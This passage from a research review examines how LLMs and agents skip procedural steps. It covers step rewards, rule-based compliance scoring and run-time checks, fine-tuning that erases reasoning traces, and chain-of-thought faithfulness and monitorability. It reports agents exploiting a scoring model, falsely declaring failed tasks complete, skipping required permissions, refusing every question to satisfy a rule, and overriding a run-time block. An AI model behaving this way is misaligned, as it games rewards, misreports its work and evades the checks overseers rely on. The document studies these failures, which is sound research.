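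*Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, points out that a reward for passing tests cannot distinguish a robust fix from a lucky one. It therefore also scores how a coding agent worked, including whether the agent wrote a test that reproduced the problem.

### When step rewards go wrong

Rewarding a model for its steps can encourage it to produce unnecessary ones. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems. Rewarding each correct intermediate calculation gave 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for rewarding only the answer. The abstract also reports more valid steps, but in the detailed results on 45 questions, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model. The step-rewarded model often repeated steps or added unnecessary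 ones. Putting 90% of the weight on steps and 10% on the answer raised the share of sound solutions to 60%, with 61.1% accuracy.

Researchers have tried several ways to prevent this. *LongTraceRL* (2026) gives its step reward only when the answer is right, and *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses rules that can only lower the reward, for example when an agent keeps repeating a command. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) scores the process only in failed attempts, on the grounds that successful ones already meet all its criteria. That method would not penalize the omissions in the patient-advocacy cases, where agents succeeded without getting the required permission.

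AgentLTL discourages padding because an extra tool call can break a rule about the number of calls and increases the distance from the reference trajectory. It scores with fixed rules, so there is no scoring model to exploit. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025), training with a model that scored each turn collapsed after only 30 updates, which the researchers attribute to the agents exploiting flaws in the scoring.

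AgentLTL still combines everything into one number for the whole trajectory. As *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, this penalises correct steps in failed attempts and reinforces wrong steps in successful ones. The Wikipedia experiment suggests that this matters. Combining the rewards for the search and the answer led to 33.5% exact answers, while giving the search its own credit led to 50.1%.

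### Results of the training

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 examples from 15 simplified templates. The templates needed three to seven tool calls and used only four tools. Some examples had an extra call at the start or end, so that the model could not succeed by memorising fixed sequences. The model made 16 attempts at each example. Training adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

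The first four rows of the table are test sets of short procedures, and the last is the full benchmark.

| Test set | Cases | Compliance before | Compliance after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training templates, new numbers | 83 | 0.564 | 0.850 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| The same, with optional extra calls | 100 | 0.619 | 0.769 | 12.0% | 46.0% |
| Two templates left out of training | 39 | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
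| Training templates, renamed tools | 39 | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 360 | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

On the templates left out of training, accuracy rose by 38.5 points and compliance by 17.5. When the tools were renamed, such as "verify_checksum" for "tool_a", accuracy rose by the same amount but compliance by only 12.5. These are changes in the average score multiplied by 100, so they do not show how many more attempts followed every rule. After training, the model still broke rules that made up about a fifth of the total weight.

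On the templates left out of training, where the prompt described a procedure with a different structure, the tuned model answered 18 of the 39 cases correctly, up from 3 before tuning. This is the most relevant result, because the studies that taught a single reasoning template from worked examples did not test their models on a different template.

However, the 17.5-point gain is an average of two very different results. On 15 cases in which the agent had to repeat a calculation until it reached a target, compliance rose by 33.3 points. On 24 cases in which each result determined which tool to call next, compliance rose by only 7.6 points, although accuracy rose by 41.7 points. The model had also practised short loops and branches in other templates, so the new procedures combined familiar parts.

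The full benchmark includes one template with tools that never appeared in training, in which the agent explores a network of connected items. Accuracy on this template rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. Across the whole benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The starting model had often cycled through the tools without making progress, repeatedly breaking the ordering rules, so part of the gain in compliance comes from avoiding these loops. That explanation doesn't apply to the four smaller test sets, where the number of calls hardly changed.

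### Templates that improved and one that got worse

The averages hide large differences between templates. The next table combines the four smaller test sets and shows six of the templates used in training.

| Procedure | Cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, a branch, a final call | 14 | 0% | 100% | 0.373 | 0.987 |
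| Two branches from one result, then merge | 12 | 8.3% | 100% | 0.707 | 0.971 |
| Two calls, a branch, a final call | 14 | 0% | 78.6% | 0.589 | 0.915 |
| Process each item, with an extra call for some | 20 | 5.0% | 70.0% | 0.572 | 0.883 |
| Process two items, filter them, add up | 18 | 0% | 5.6% | 0.707 | 0.505 |
| Two-by-two nested loop, then add up | 7 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.956 | 0.560 |

In the nested-loop template, the agent computes two values, makes two more calls for each, and adds up the four results. The starting model got six of seven cases right, and the tuned model got only one. Elkoussy and Perez say the starting model's success meant little, because it made very few calls and happened to satisfy a permissive rule. They report that the tuned model attempted the whole loop and failed.

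This explanation is hard to reconcile with the figures. Skipping the inner calls should have broken the rules about sequence and counts, yet the starting model's compliance was 0.956. The model would also have had trouble finding the right total without the results of those calls. Training may have damaged something the model could already do, although seven cases are too few to be sure. Accuracy on a harder template from the full benchmark, with nested loops and branches, was still 0% after training.

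### Objections to the result

The experiment used one small model, and the researchers say they have not repeated it with other sizes or model families. A larger model stores more facts and may be more likely to answer from memory, which could make the habit harder to change.

The tools are also far simpler than a real agent's. They never fail, and they always return the same result for the same input. The prompt states the procedure in full, whereas agents in the patient-advocacy cases often had to recognise for themselves that a step was required.

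A more serious problem is that the training and the test used the same kind of score. In both, a program derived rules in the same six layers from a reference trajectory. Better compliance may therefore partly reflect adaptation to this way of scoring. The increase in accuracy is somewhat reassuring, because a model that had learned only to satisfy the rules would not necessarily give more correct answers, but the reward also depended on the correct answer.

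The experiment also can't show which part of the reward was responsible for the result. Half of the reward came from the answer and from closeness to the reference trajectory, and the closeness score also penalises missing calls. The researchers report no training run with an answer-only reward for comparison. Such a run might have done well on this benchmark, because most calls produce numbers the agent needs, so skipping one would usually make the answer wrong and lower the reward. The case for rewarding compliance is strongest where a step doesn't affect the answer, and this benchmark contains few such steps.

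Finally, a model may satisfy a rule without serving the rule's purpose. For example, a medical agent could run the required check for dangerous drug combinations and then ignore the result. In the arithmetic procedures, ignoring a result breaks the rules about arguments because later calls depend on earlier results, but with many real checks, the next call doesn't depend on the result.

Another experiment by Elkoussy and Perez shows how this can happen, though it involved no training. They asked agents where functions and classes were defined in a software project. One rule required that every file and function named in the answer appear in something the agent had read. A strict prompt told the agents to obey this rule or say they did not know. For the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, 91.7% of the answers that satisfied the rule were refusals, which pass because they name no files or functions.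 An agent that opened the wrong file and gave it as the answer could also pass. If this rule were the whole reward, a model could get the maximum reward by refusing every question.

### The same rules as run-time checks

AgentLTL can also apply its rules while an agent is working. Before each tool call, a program adds the proposed call to the trajectory so far and blocks the call if it would definitely break a rule. In the milder version, the agent receives a warning and can try something else or override the block by repeating exactly the same call. In the stricter version, the run ends after three violations of the same rule.

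The table shows the effect of the milder version on the seven untuned models.

| Model | Compliance without checks | Compliance with checks | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 50.8% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 55.6% | 78.6% |
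| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 98.9% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 94.4% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 82.8% | 76.7% |

Compliance rose in five of the seven models. Accuracy rose in only two and fell in five, although the researchers state that the checks improved it in most models. Average accuracy increased by 1.9 points, entirely because of large gains in Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Pro became more compliant but much less accurate, perhaps because the warnings disrupted a way of working that had usually led to the right answer. In three models (Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6), compliance was lower under the stricter version than under the other two conditions, probably because an agent can't complete the remaining steps once its run has ended.

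Run-time checks also can't enforce every rule. A program can block an agent that tries to send a patient's records before getting consent, because the violation is certain at that moment. It can't do the same for a rule that a citation must follow every search, because the agent might still add the citation at any point before the run ends. A reward doesn't have this limitation, since the program calculates it from the complete trajectory.

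The results don't show whether training or checking works better, because the researchers didn't test the checks on the 4-billion-parameter model or train any of the seven larger ones. Run-time checks need no training, but someone has to write rules for every procedure the agent will use. The tuned model needed rules only during training, and it worked from the prompt alone on templates left out of training.

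## Fine-tuning that removes the reasoning

Many fine-tuning projects have nothing to do with reasoning steps. A company that wants a model to answer chemistry questions, for example, usually trains it on a collection of questions and answers. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four small reasoning models this way. Three of them almost entirely stopped writing reasoning traces for chemistry questions, while their answers to those questions improved.

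### Valid, empty, missing and truncated traces

A reasoning model marks where its reasoning trace begins and ends. Twist and colleagues call a trace valid if it is complete and contains text, and if a program can separate it from the answer. A trace is empty if there is nothing between the markers, missing if the program finds no trace, and truncated if it begins but never properly ends. A truncated reply has no separate answer, so it counts as wrong. A valid trace may still be mistaken or unfaithful, because these categories concern only form.

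The researchers report both overall accuracy and accuracy among replies with a valid trace. Suppose a tuned model gives 100 replies, and 20 have a valid trace. If 16 of those 20 are right, and 50 of the other 80 are right, then overall accuracy is 66%, accuracy with a valid trace is 80%, and the valid rate is 20%. Neither accuracy figure shows how few replies have a valid trace. The 80% also doesn't prove that the traces help, because the model may have kept reasoning mainly on the easier questions.

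### Four models tuned on chemistry answers

The training set contained 2,674 chemistry questions. Each answer gave an explanation and then the result, without a separately marked reasoning trace. The researchers tested the models every 100 training steps on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and EvalPlus, a set of programming problems. The table shows percentages before training and after 2,000 steps, averaged over two training runs. Each model used its default format for examples without a trace.

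| Model | Task | Accuracy | Valid traces | Accuracy with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 28.9 → 54.1 | 73.0 → 0.0 | 39.6 → too few |
| | GSM8K | 95.3 → 79.5 | 98.4 → 60.2 | 96.8 → 98.4 |
| | EvalPlus | 65.6 → 67.4 | 93.8 → 92.0 | 70.0 → 73.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 23.8 → 19.9 | 83.6 → 59.2 | 28.5 → 33.6 |
| | GSM8K | 96.5 → 41.4 | 99.6 → 44.9 | 96.9 → 92.2 |
| | EvalPlus | 74.2 → 71.7 | 99.2 → 97.3 | 74.8 → 73.7 |
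| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 32.4 → 54.5 | 57.4 → 0.2 | 51.7 → too few |
| | GSM8K | 85.9 → 69.9 | 93.8 → 58.6 | 89.2 → 76.0 |
| | EvalPlus | 66.8 → 58.4 | 91.4 → 68.6 | 73.1 → 67.5 |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 34.0 → 53.5 | 73.0 → 0.0 | 46.5 → too few |
| | GSM8K | 94.5 → 92.4 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 94.5 → 92.5 |
| | EvalPlus | 67.6 → 66.4 | 89.8 → 88.5 | 75.2 → 75.0 |

The traces disappeared quickly on chemistry, where Qwen3-8B's valid rate fell to about 10% after 400 steps and reached zero by step 700 in both runs. On GSM8K the rate fell more slowly and was still falling at the end. In one run, it dropped from 65.2% to 60.5% over the last 400 steps.

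Chemistry scores improved partly because skipping the trace avoided unfinished replies. Before training, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B left 27% of their chemistry traces incomplete, and all of those replies counted as wrong. The tuned models may also have moved their reasoning into the reply, since the answers they trained on began with an explanation. The researchers did not check the replies for reasoning, so the missing traces do not prove that the models stopped reasoning.

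Accuracy often stayed high when the trace was valid, so Twist and colleagues suggest that the models may forget to reason before they answer. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, however, their detailed figures suggest that nearly all the lost accuracy came from traces that the model began but didn't finish. After training, 21.7% of its traces were empty and 18.2% were truncated. Of every hundred replies, 79.5 were correct, and about 59 of those had valid traces. The other 20 must have had empty traces, so the model got about 93% of the replies with empty traces right.

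Olmo-3-7B kept writing traces but often failed to end them. On chemistry they mostly reached the 32,768-token limit, while on GSM8K the model usually stopped long before the limit without closing the trace. Less training would have done less damage, since Olmo-3-7B still solved 79.9% of the GSM8K problems when its chemistry accuracy peaked.

The reasoning traces that models still produced after fine-tuning were sometimes worse than before. Llama-R1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K when it produced a valid trace fell by 13 points. Qwen3-8B's traces declined less in quality. GPT-5 mini judged 94 of 100 sampled traces correct before fine-tuning and 92 of another 100 afterwards.

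The larger Qwen3-14B also lost its reasoning traces on chemistry questions. When the researchers tuned Qwen3-8B on maths or code instead, the loss was often greatest in the subject it was trained on. A lower learning rate delayed the loss, but the models then learned less chemistry.

### The training loss and how to mask it

A training example without a reasoning trace still has to fit the model's format. One option is to insert the opening and closing markers with nothing between them, which teaches the model to close the trace as soon as it opens it. The other is to leave out the markers, which teaches the model to begin with the answer. Either way, training treats the absence of a trace as part of the correct output, even though the dataset just happened not to include one.

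The better format differed between models, and the default was not reliably safer. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B kept 96.3% valid traces when the examples had no markers and 60.2% when they had an empty trace, its default. Llama-R1-8B, which omits the markers by default, kept 70.9% valid traces on chemistry when the examples contained an empty trace and almost none when they didn't.

Loss masking leaves the empty trace in the example but excludes its tokens from the loss. The model still learns the answer but no longer gets a direct reward for closing the trace immediately. Twist and colleagues tested this method and a version that also excluded the question. For comparison, they had GPT-5 mini write a short summary of the reasoning for each training question, which worked for 90% of the examples. The table gives accuracy first and the share of valid traces second.

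| Model | Task | Default | Trace masked | Trace and question masked | Teacher-written traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chemistry | 54.1 / 0.0 | 42.8 / 81.4 | 45.1 / 83.0 | 50.8 / 99.2 |
| | GSM8K | 79.5 / 60.2 | 96.5 / 99.8 | 96.5 / 99.6 | 96.7 / 99.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Chemistry | 19.9 / 59.2 | 20.7 / 61.9 | 31.8 / 71.3 | 10.9 / 23.6 |
| | GSM8K | 41.4 / 44.9 | 64.8 / 69.3 | 49.8 / 52.5 | 21.1 / 21.9 |
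| Llama-R1-8B | Chemistry | 54.5 / 0.2 | 41.8 / 61.7 | 38.9 / 53.7 | 55.3 / 98.2 |
| | GSM8K | 69.9 / 58.6 | 71.7 / 100.0 | 77.5 / 99.0 | 68.4 / 100.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | Chemistry | 53.5 / 0.0 | 44.3 / 75.4 | 50.0 / 82.0 | 44.7 / 97.9 |
| | GSM8K | 92.4 / 99.4 | 94.7 / 100.0 | 92.6 / 100.0 | 92.8 / 100.0 |

Masking clearly worked for Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, whose share of valid chemistry traces rose from zero to between 75 and 83%. Their chemistry accuracy was 3.5 to 11.3 points lower than after ordinary training, partly because most of the remaining faulty traces were truncated and therefore counted as wrong.

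The evidence is weaker for Llama-R1-8B and Olmo-3-7B because their masked examples also differed in format from the default ones. The masked examples contained an empty trace, while the default examples had no markers. When trained on examples with an unmasked empty trace, Llama-R1-8B wrote valid traces 70.9% of the time on chemistry, and Olmo-3-7B did so 79.7% of the time on GSM8K. Both rates are higher than either masked version achieved, so the improvement in these two models may come from the format rather than the masking.

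Llama-R1-8B also shows that a model can keep its traces and still get worse. After it was trained with the trace masked, it gave a valid trace in every GSM8K reply, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 71.7%.

Teacher-written traces preserved the form best in three models, consistent with the gains other researchers got by training on written-out steps. But after training on them, Olmo-3-7B left 78% of its GSM8K traces unfinished, even though all the teacher's traces had a closing marker. Twist and colleagues suspect an interaction with the model's earlier reinforcement learning but did not test this.

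None of these prompts prescribed reasoning steps, so the valid rate does not measure how well the models follow such steps. But a tuned model that no longer writes a trace can't follow an instruction about what the trace should contain.

### Whether the answer still depends on the steps

Even if a fine-tuned model still writes out its steps, they may influence its answer less. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). They tuned the models on medical, common-sense or maths questions, and only the maths data included reasoning. They then asked the models for numbered steps followed by an answer.

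One test cut the steps off after 25, 50 or 75% and had the model answer from what was left. If the answer stayed the same, the deleted steps probably had little influence on it. A second test replaced the later steps with dots. A third reworded them, and in that test an unchanged answer is a good sign, because the same argument in other words should lead to the same conclusion.

The paper reports that faithfulness fell on average across four datasets. It fell mainly in Llama-3-8B after training on medical or common-sense questions, while the two GPT models hardly changed. These tests can't distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning steps from one that can answer an easy question without them.

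In one example, the steps contained little reasoning after fine-tuning. The question described a man with a painful eye and blurry vision. Before tuning, Llama-3-8B went through his age, contact lenses and medical history, argued for herpes simplex keratitis, and then chose herpes zoster keratitis. After tuning on common-sense questions, it wrote ten steps that all repeated that he had pain or blurry vision and needed immediate attention, then chose the same diagnosis. Counting the steps or comparing the answers would not have revealed the change.

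Later studies also found that rewarding only the answer can weaken the link between reasoning and answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness often declined when models that process images and text were trained for accuracy with reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers only when the reasoning was consistent with them helped preserve the link.

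Training can also make a model's reasoning informative again. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took three models whose reasoning had become less informative about their behaviour and trained them to make the trace and the output carry more information about each other. This restored most or all of what a monitor could learn from the traces, and the gains correlated with better faithfulness.

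A prompt seems to achieve much less. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to classify the sentiment of a text and explain why each step was necessary. The model wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but the share of steps that the answer depended on rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

However, a model can still give wrong answers after its faithfulness scores improve. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examined 15 cases in which training had raised several faithfulness scores at once. The reasoning often supported the chosen answer more consistently than before, but in four cases that answer was wrong.

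### Training models to skip steps

In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) deliberately shortened the reasoning. They used three artificial tasks: algebra with unfamiliar symbols, addition of long numbers, and working out which way someone faces after a series of turns. They trained a model on full solutions with the instruction "Solve it in n steps", then asked it to use one or two fewer steps.

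On the algebra task, Llama 2 almost always used the requested number of steps, but with one step fewer it got only 8% of the answers right. On the other two tasks, it hardly ever shortened its solutions until the researchers added examples that they had shortened themselves.

In each of five rounds, the researchers kept only the shortened solutions that reached the right answer, mixed them with the full ones and trained again. The final models received no instruction about the number of steps. The table compares Llama 2 trained only on full solutions with the version from the fifth round.

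| Task | Average steps | Accuracy on familiar lengths | Accuracy on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 3.19 → 2.43 | 99.9% → 99.8% | 7.9% → 8.1% |
| Addition | 2.86 → 1.46 | 100% → 99.2% | 0% → 4.8% |
| Directions | 7.01 → 6.45 | 100% → 100% | 42.0% → 51.8% |

Using fewer steps therefore barely reduced accuracy, and the models did somewhat better on problems longer than any in their training data. A second model, phi-3-mini, gained 7 to 11 points on the hardest problems. Extra training on the full solutions alone did not produce the same gains.

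The filter explains much of the difference from the chemistry experiment. Liu and colleagues removed steps only where the model could still reach the right answer, whereas the chemistry data had no reasoning traces for any question, easy or hard. But the filter tested only the answer and the number of steps, so an example could pass even if it left out a check that a user had asked for.

Newer research suggests that training models to reason more briefly can make their reasoning less faithful, which accuracy does not measure. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways of training models to use fewer tokens. Faithfulness, measured by how well the reasoning matched a model's decisions on related questions, fell in most settings, mainly because the models became less consistent. However, when the researchers inserted something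 into the prompt that changed the answer, the models still acknowledged its influence, even in much shorter traces.

### Training the actions and leaving the reasoning alone

An agent may reason well and still act badly, for example by repeating a command that has already failed. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, tried to correct such actions in Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter model, without changing its reasoning. They used 1,590 successful coding trajectories from a stronger model and divided the tokens into three groups.

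- Context, such as the user's request and tool results, made up 83% of the tokens and did not count towards the loss.
- Reasoning made up another 11%. The model did not learn to imitate it, but a penalty applied if the model's own probabilities for this text drifted from those of the starting model.
- Actions made up less than 6%, and only these had the usual loss. They included tool calls and the markers that end the reasoning and the turn.

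The penalty for a trajectory is

penalty = eᴿ − R − 1

where R is the average difference between the starting and tuned models' log probabilities for the reasoning tokens. It is zero if the average has not moved, and about 0.005 if R is 0.1. Because it uses an average, changes in opposite directions can cancel out. In practice it contributed less than 0.5% of the loss. Sandha and colleagues conclude that the reasoning stayed close to the original mainly because the model never trained on it and the update was small.

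The marker that ends the reasoning counted as an action, but this did not teach the model to write empty traces. In these examples, the marker came after actual reasoning, while in the chemistry data it came right after the opening marker.

The researchers tested the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The table gives averages over three runs of the starting model and four of the tuned one. The figures for repeated steps come instead from a language model's judgments of three runs of each model on 58 of the tasks.

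| | Starting model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 56.3 | 61.5 |
| Failed tasks that the agent declared complete | 23.7 | 19.8 |
| Median reasoning tokens per call | 2,144 | 2,055 |
| Attempts that repeated a failed step | 45.4% | 36.8% |

The amount of reasoning hardly changed, while the agent passed more tasks and made fewer false claims of success. This is promising, but the content of the reasoning may still have changed. The researchers also did not train a version to imitate both the reasoning and the actions, so the experiment doesn't show how much treating actions separately contributed.

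The gain also depended on rounding the model's parameters throughout training. Such a small update mostly disappears when developers round the parameters for release, so the researchers trained with the same rounding. A version trained with the same loss but without the rounding reasoned about as much as the starting model and passed only 56.5 tasks.

The tuned model did not get better at checking its work, even though 79% of submissions in the training data came after a test run. The judge found missing or weak verification about as often as before fine-tuning, including in around half of the successful attempts.

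## Why models leave out steps: the explanations compared

The experiment with Nemotron-3.5 doesn't show why the tuned model's verification was still often missing or weak. Several explanations are possible. The instruction may lose influence as the text grows, or a trained way of working may override it. The model may be unable to do the step, or may lose track of where it is in the procedure. Its training may have rewarded only the answer, or the step may look unnecessary.

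These explanations can overlap. For example, a model could learn a habit of skipping steps from answer-only rewards. But each explanation makes some predictions that the others don't.

### The instruction loses influence as the text grows

If models leave out steps because the instruction is too far back in the text, they should omit steps more often as that distance grows, and repeating the instruction just before the step should prevent many of the omissions.

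In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning before answering makes models worse at following other instructions. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, and ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions with several connected requirements. Each model answered once directly and once after a prompt to think step by step about the requirements. On IFEval, the share of requirements met fell for every model except Mixtral-8x7B, and the average drop across the 13 models with listed scores was 5.6 points. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. All models did worse on ComplexBench, though DeepSeek-V3 lost just 0.1 points.

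The researchers then measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. When models answered after reasoning, they usually gave less attention to the requirements in the prompt, and the drop was larger on average where reasoning had lowered compliance.

This doesn't prove that lost attention caused the failures. Attention weights add up to 1, so extra text tends to leave less attention for each earlier token, even when reasoning helps. The layer-by-layer measurements cover two small models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Reasoning length barely correlated with the change in compliance, although longer reasoning should dilute attention to the instruction more. Some of the drop in compliance may also come from scoring. In one example, an Italian haiku failed a rule against commas even though the only commas were in the reasoning before it.

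A follow-up by Senthil Kumar (2026), *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, found a smaller and less consistent effect by switching thinking mode on and off in the same models without changing the request. With thinking on, the share of IFEval prompts that models fully complied with fell by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points in five Qwen3 models. It rose in three of four Hunyuan models from Tencent and did not change in the fourth.

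The average changes are small because gains on some requirements offset losses on others. Thinking helped with requirements that take planning, such as a total word count, and hurt with exact ones, such as a ban on commas. Senthil Kumar defined these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same split appeared in all four Hunyuan models. Much of the harm came from longer answers, which give a model more chances to make a mistake. Among Qwen3 answers of similar length with and without thinking, the loss on exact requirements shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. Failures on these requirements were no more likely with longer traces, which is evidence against the explanation that the trace dilutes the instruction.

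Repeating the instruction tests the effect of distance more directly. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark of 420 maths problems with one to three requirements about the wording or format of the response. Repeating the requirements at the end of the reasoning trace raised the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met all of them from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its maths accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%. Repetition brings the instruction closer to the answer, but it also adds emphasis, so distance may not explain the whole gain.

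Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how a prompt's influence fades inside models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by the same human-written text, then compared the model's internal values. In the deeper layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^−α, where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7. Ten times as much text would therefore leave 20 to 28% of the difference. Increasing the models' attention to the instruction improved compliance, though they also began to echo it. This intervention is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but Xiang warns that attention weights alone are a misleading measure of a prompt's influence.

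The decay may matter less for a procedure, because the model can use the text it has already written to continue. After "Step 3", it can predict the next heading even if the original prompt has little direct influence. Xiang's fixed text removes this cue by design.

Agents may also keep performing required actions for longer than they obey prohibitions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents increasingly broke prohibitions as a conversation grew but kept performing required actions, possibly because each time an agent performs the action, it adds another example to its context. An agent would have no such examples for a check that is due only once, at the end. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50% in a DeepSeek model. But compliance with a JSON format,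 which applies to the whole reply, fell just as much in a Llama model.

Other results suggest that length alone is not enough to cause omissions. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 models on chains of simple implications between random symbols. All five instruction-tuned models still answered perfectly at 128 steps, though the test scored only answers, not steps. Liu and colleagues gave coding agents regular reminders, which raised the compliance score of only one model in four. A system in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) did reduce forgotten requirements in long searches by keeping a current list of them. The list also recorded rejected candidates and failed queries, so restating the requirements may not explain the whole improvement.

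To isolate the effect of distance, an experimenter could place the same filler text before the instruction in one run and between the instruction and the step in another. Only loss of influence predicts more omissions in the second run. The experimenter could also ask the model what the instruction was right after it skips a step. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) scores recall and compliance separately because a model may recall a requirement correctly and still not apply it. But the question itself may redirect the model's attention to the instruction, so correct recall would not rule out a temporary loss of influence.

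### A trained way of working overrides the instruction

If models leave out steps out of habit, they should do so from the start of the output, however short the text, and their behavior should be closer to what they do without the instruction. Further training should change the habit.

Fu and colleagues compared three reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The table gives the percentage of IFEval prompts on which each model met every requirement, and its score on FollowBench, a second test of instruction following.

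| Starting model → reasoning model | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4 → 78.7 | 61.8 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → s1-32B | 81.0 → 58.0 | 60.1 → 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct → OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0 → 57.1 | 59.1 → 46.7 |

Reasoning training also lengthens the text before the answer, so these drops could also be explained by instructions losing influence as the text grows. But turning on thinking in Qwen3 also adds a reasoning trace, and it lowered IFEval scores by at most 3.5 points, compared with drops of 12 to 23 points here. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the training changed more than the length of the output.

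Fu and colleagues also trained four pretrained Qwen models themselves. Fine-tuning on 18,000 long reasoning traces roughly halved Qwen2.5-7B's full compliance on MathIF, from 16.0% to 7.9%. The other three met all the requirements on only six to nine fewer problems out of 420, but they had rarely done so before fine-tuning.

The effect of habit is clearer in individual cases. When the plan changed the order of phases, Devstral-small kept its usual order. Despite an instruction about how to write its trace, Qwen3-32B was almost certain to open it with "Okay", before it had written anything that could have diluted the instruction.

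Yet a clear request can override a habit. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files when a prompt required them, and two models in the patient-advocacy cases rarely skipped a permission once they had a complete route to follow. Habits may therefore determine what a model does mainly when the instruction leaves room for interpretation.

A cleaner test would be to train two copies of one model on different workflows, with examples of equal length, and then give both a third workflow in a short prompt. If habit is the cause, each copy should drift towards the workflow it was trained on. Loss of influence would be an unlikely cause because the prompt is short.

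### The model cannot do the step or loses track of its state

If a model leaves out steps because it can't do them or has lost its place, omissions should cluster at difficult steps or where it has many similar items to keep apart. Supplying the correct current state should help a model that has lost its place, but not one that can't do the step.

The arithmetic procedures offer only limited support for inability or a long look-back as causes of skipping. Inability mostly led to wrong steps rather than missing ones, and models did not skip more when they had to look back further. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* reports that in most models the first error came within the first 10 to 40% of the procedure. This doesn't suggest that models do well until they lose track near the end, though a constant error rate would also put most first errors early.

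*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examined a model's internal values when it skipped an item. The model, which processes images as well as text, had to list the letters on seven matching panels in a strip of ten. It skipped a matching panel in 3.2% of its answers. A program reading the model's internal values could still identify the last panel written in 92.1% of skips, nearly as often as in correct answers (97.5%). However, the parts of the model that select the next panel focused on the right one in only 25.4% of skips, compared with 95.6% of correct answers. When it skipped a panel, the model usually still tracked its position in the strip but selected the wrong panel to write next. It is unknown whether the same happens when a model follows a written procedure.

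*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) describes a model that wrote ten chapters of a story, jumped to chapter 40 and finished. The paper calls the jump a "lazy" shortcut. Attention spiked just before it, but one spike doesn't show whether the model lost count or cut the work short.

*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that agents can also act on outdated information when the current version is in their context. Human reviewers found fewer such cases than the judging model did, so the reported rates are probably too high. An agent that wrongly believes it already has consent would skip asking for it.

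If a model fails at a task in one form but succeeds in another, inability does not explain the failure. The models in *ReasonIF* complied far more often in their replies than in their reasoning traces, so they were often able to follow the rules they broke in the traces. Still, meeting a requirement briefly may differ from keeping to it. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) found that the gap between understanding a requirement and maintaining it throughout a response helped predict how quickly compliance fell as the researchers added more requirements.

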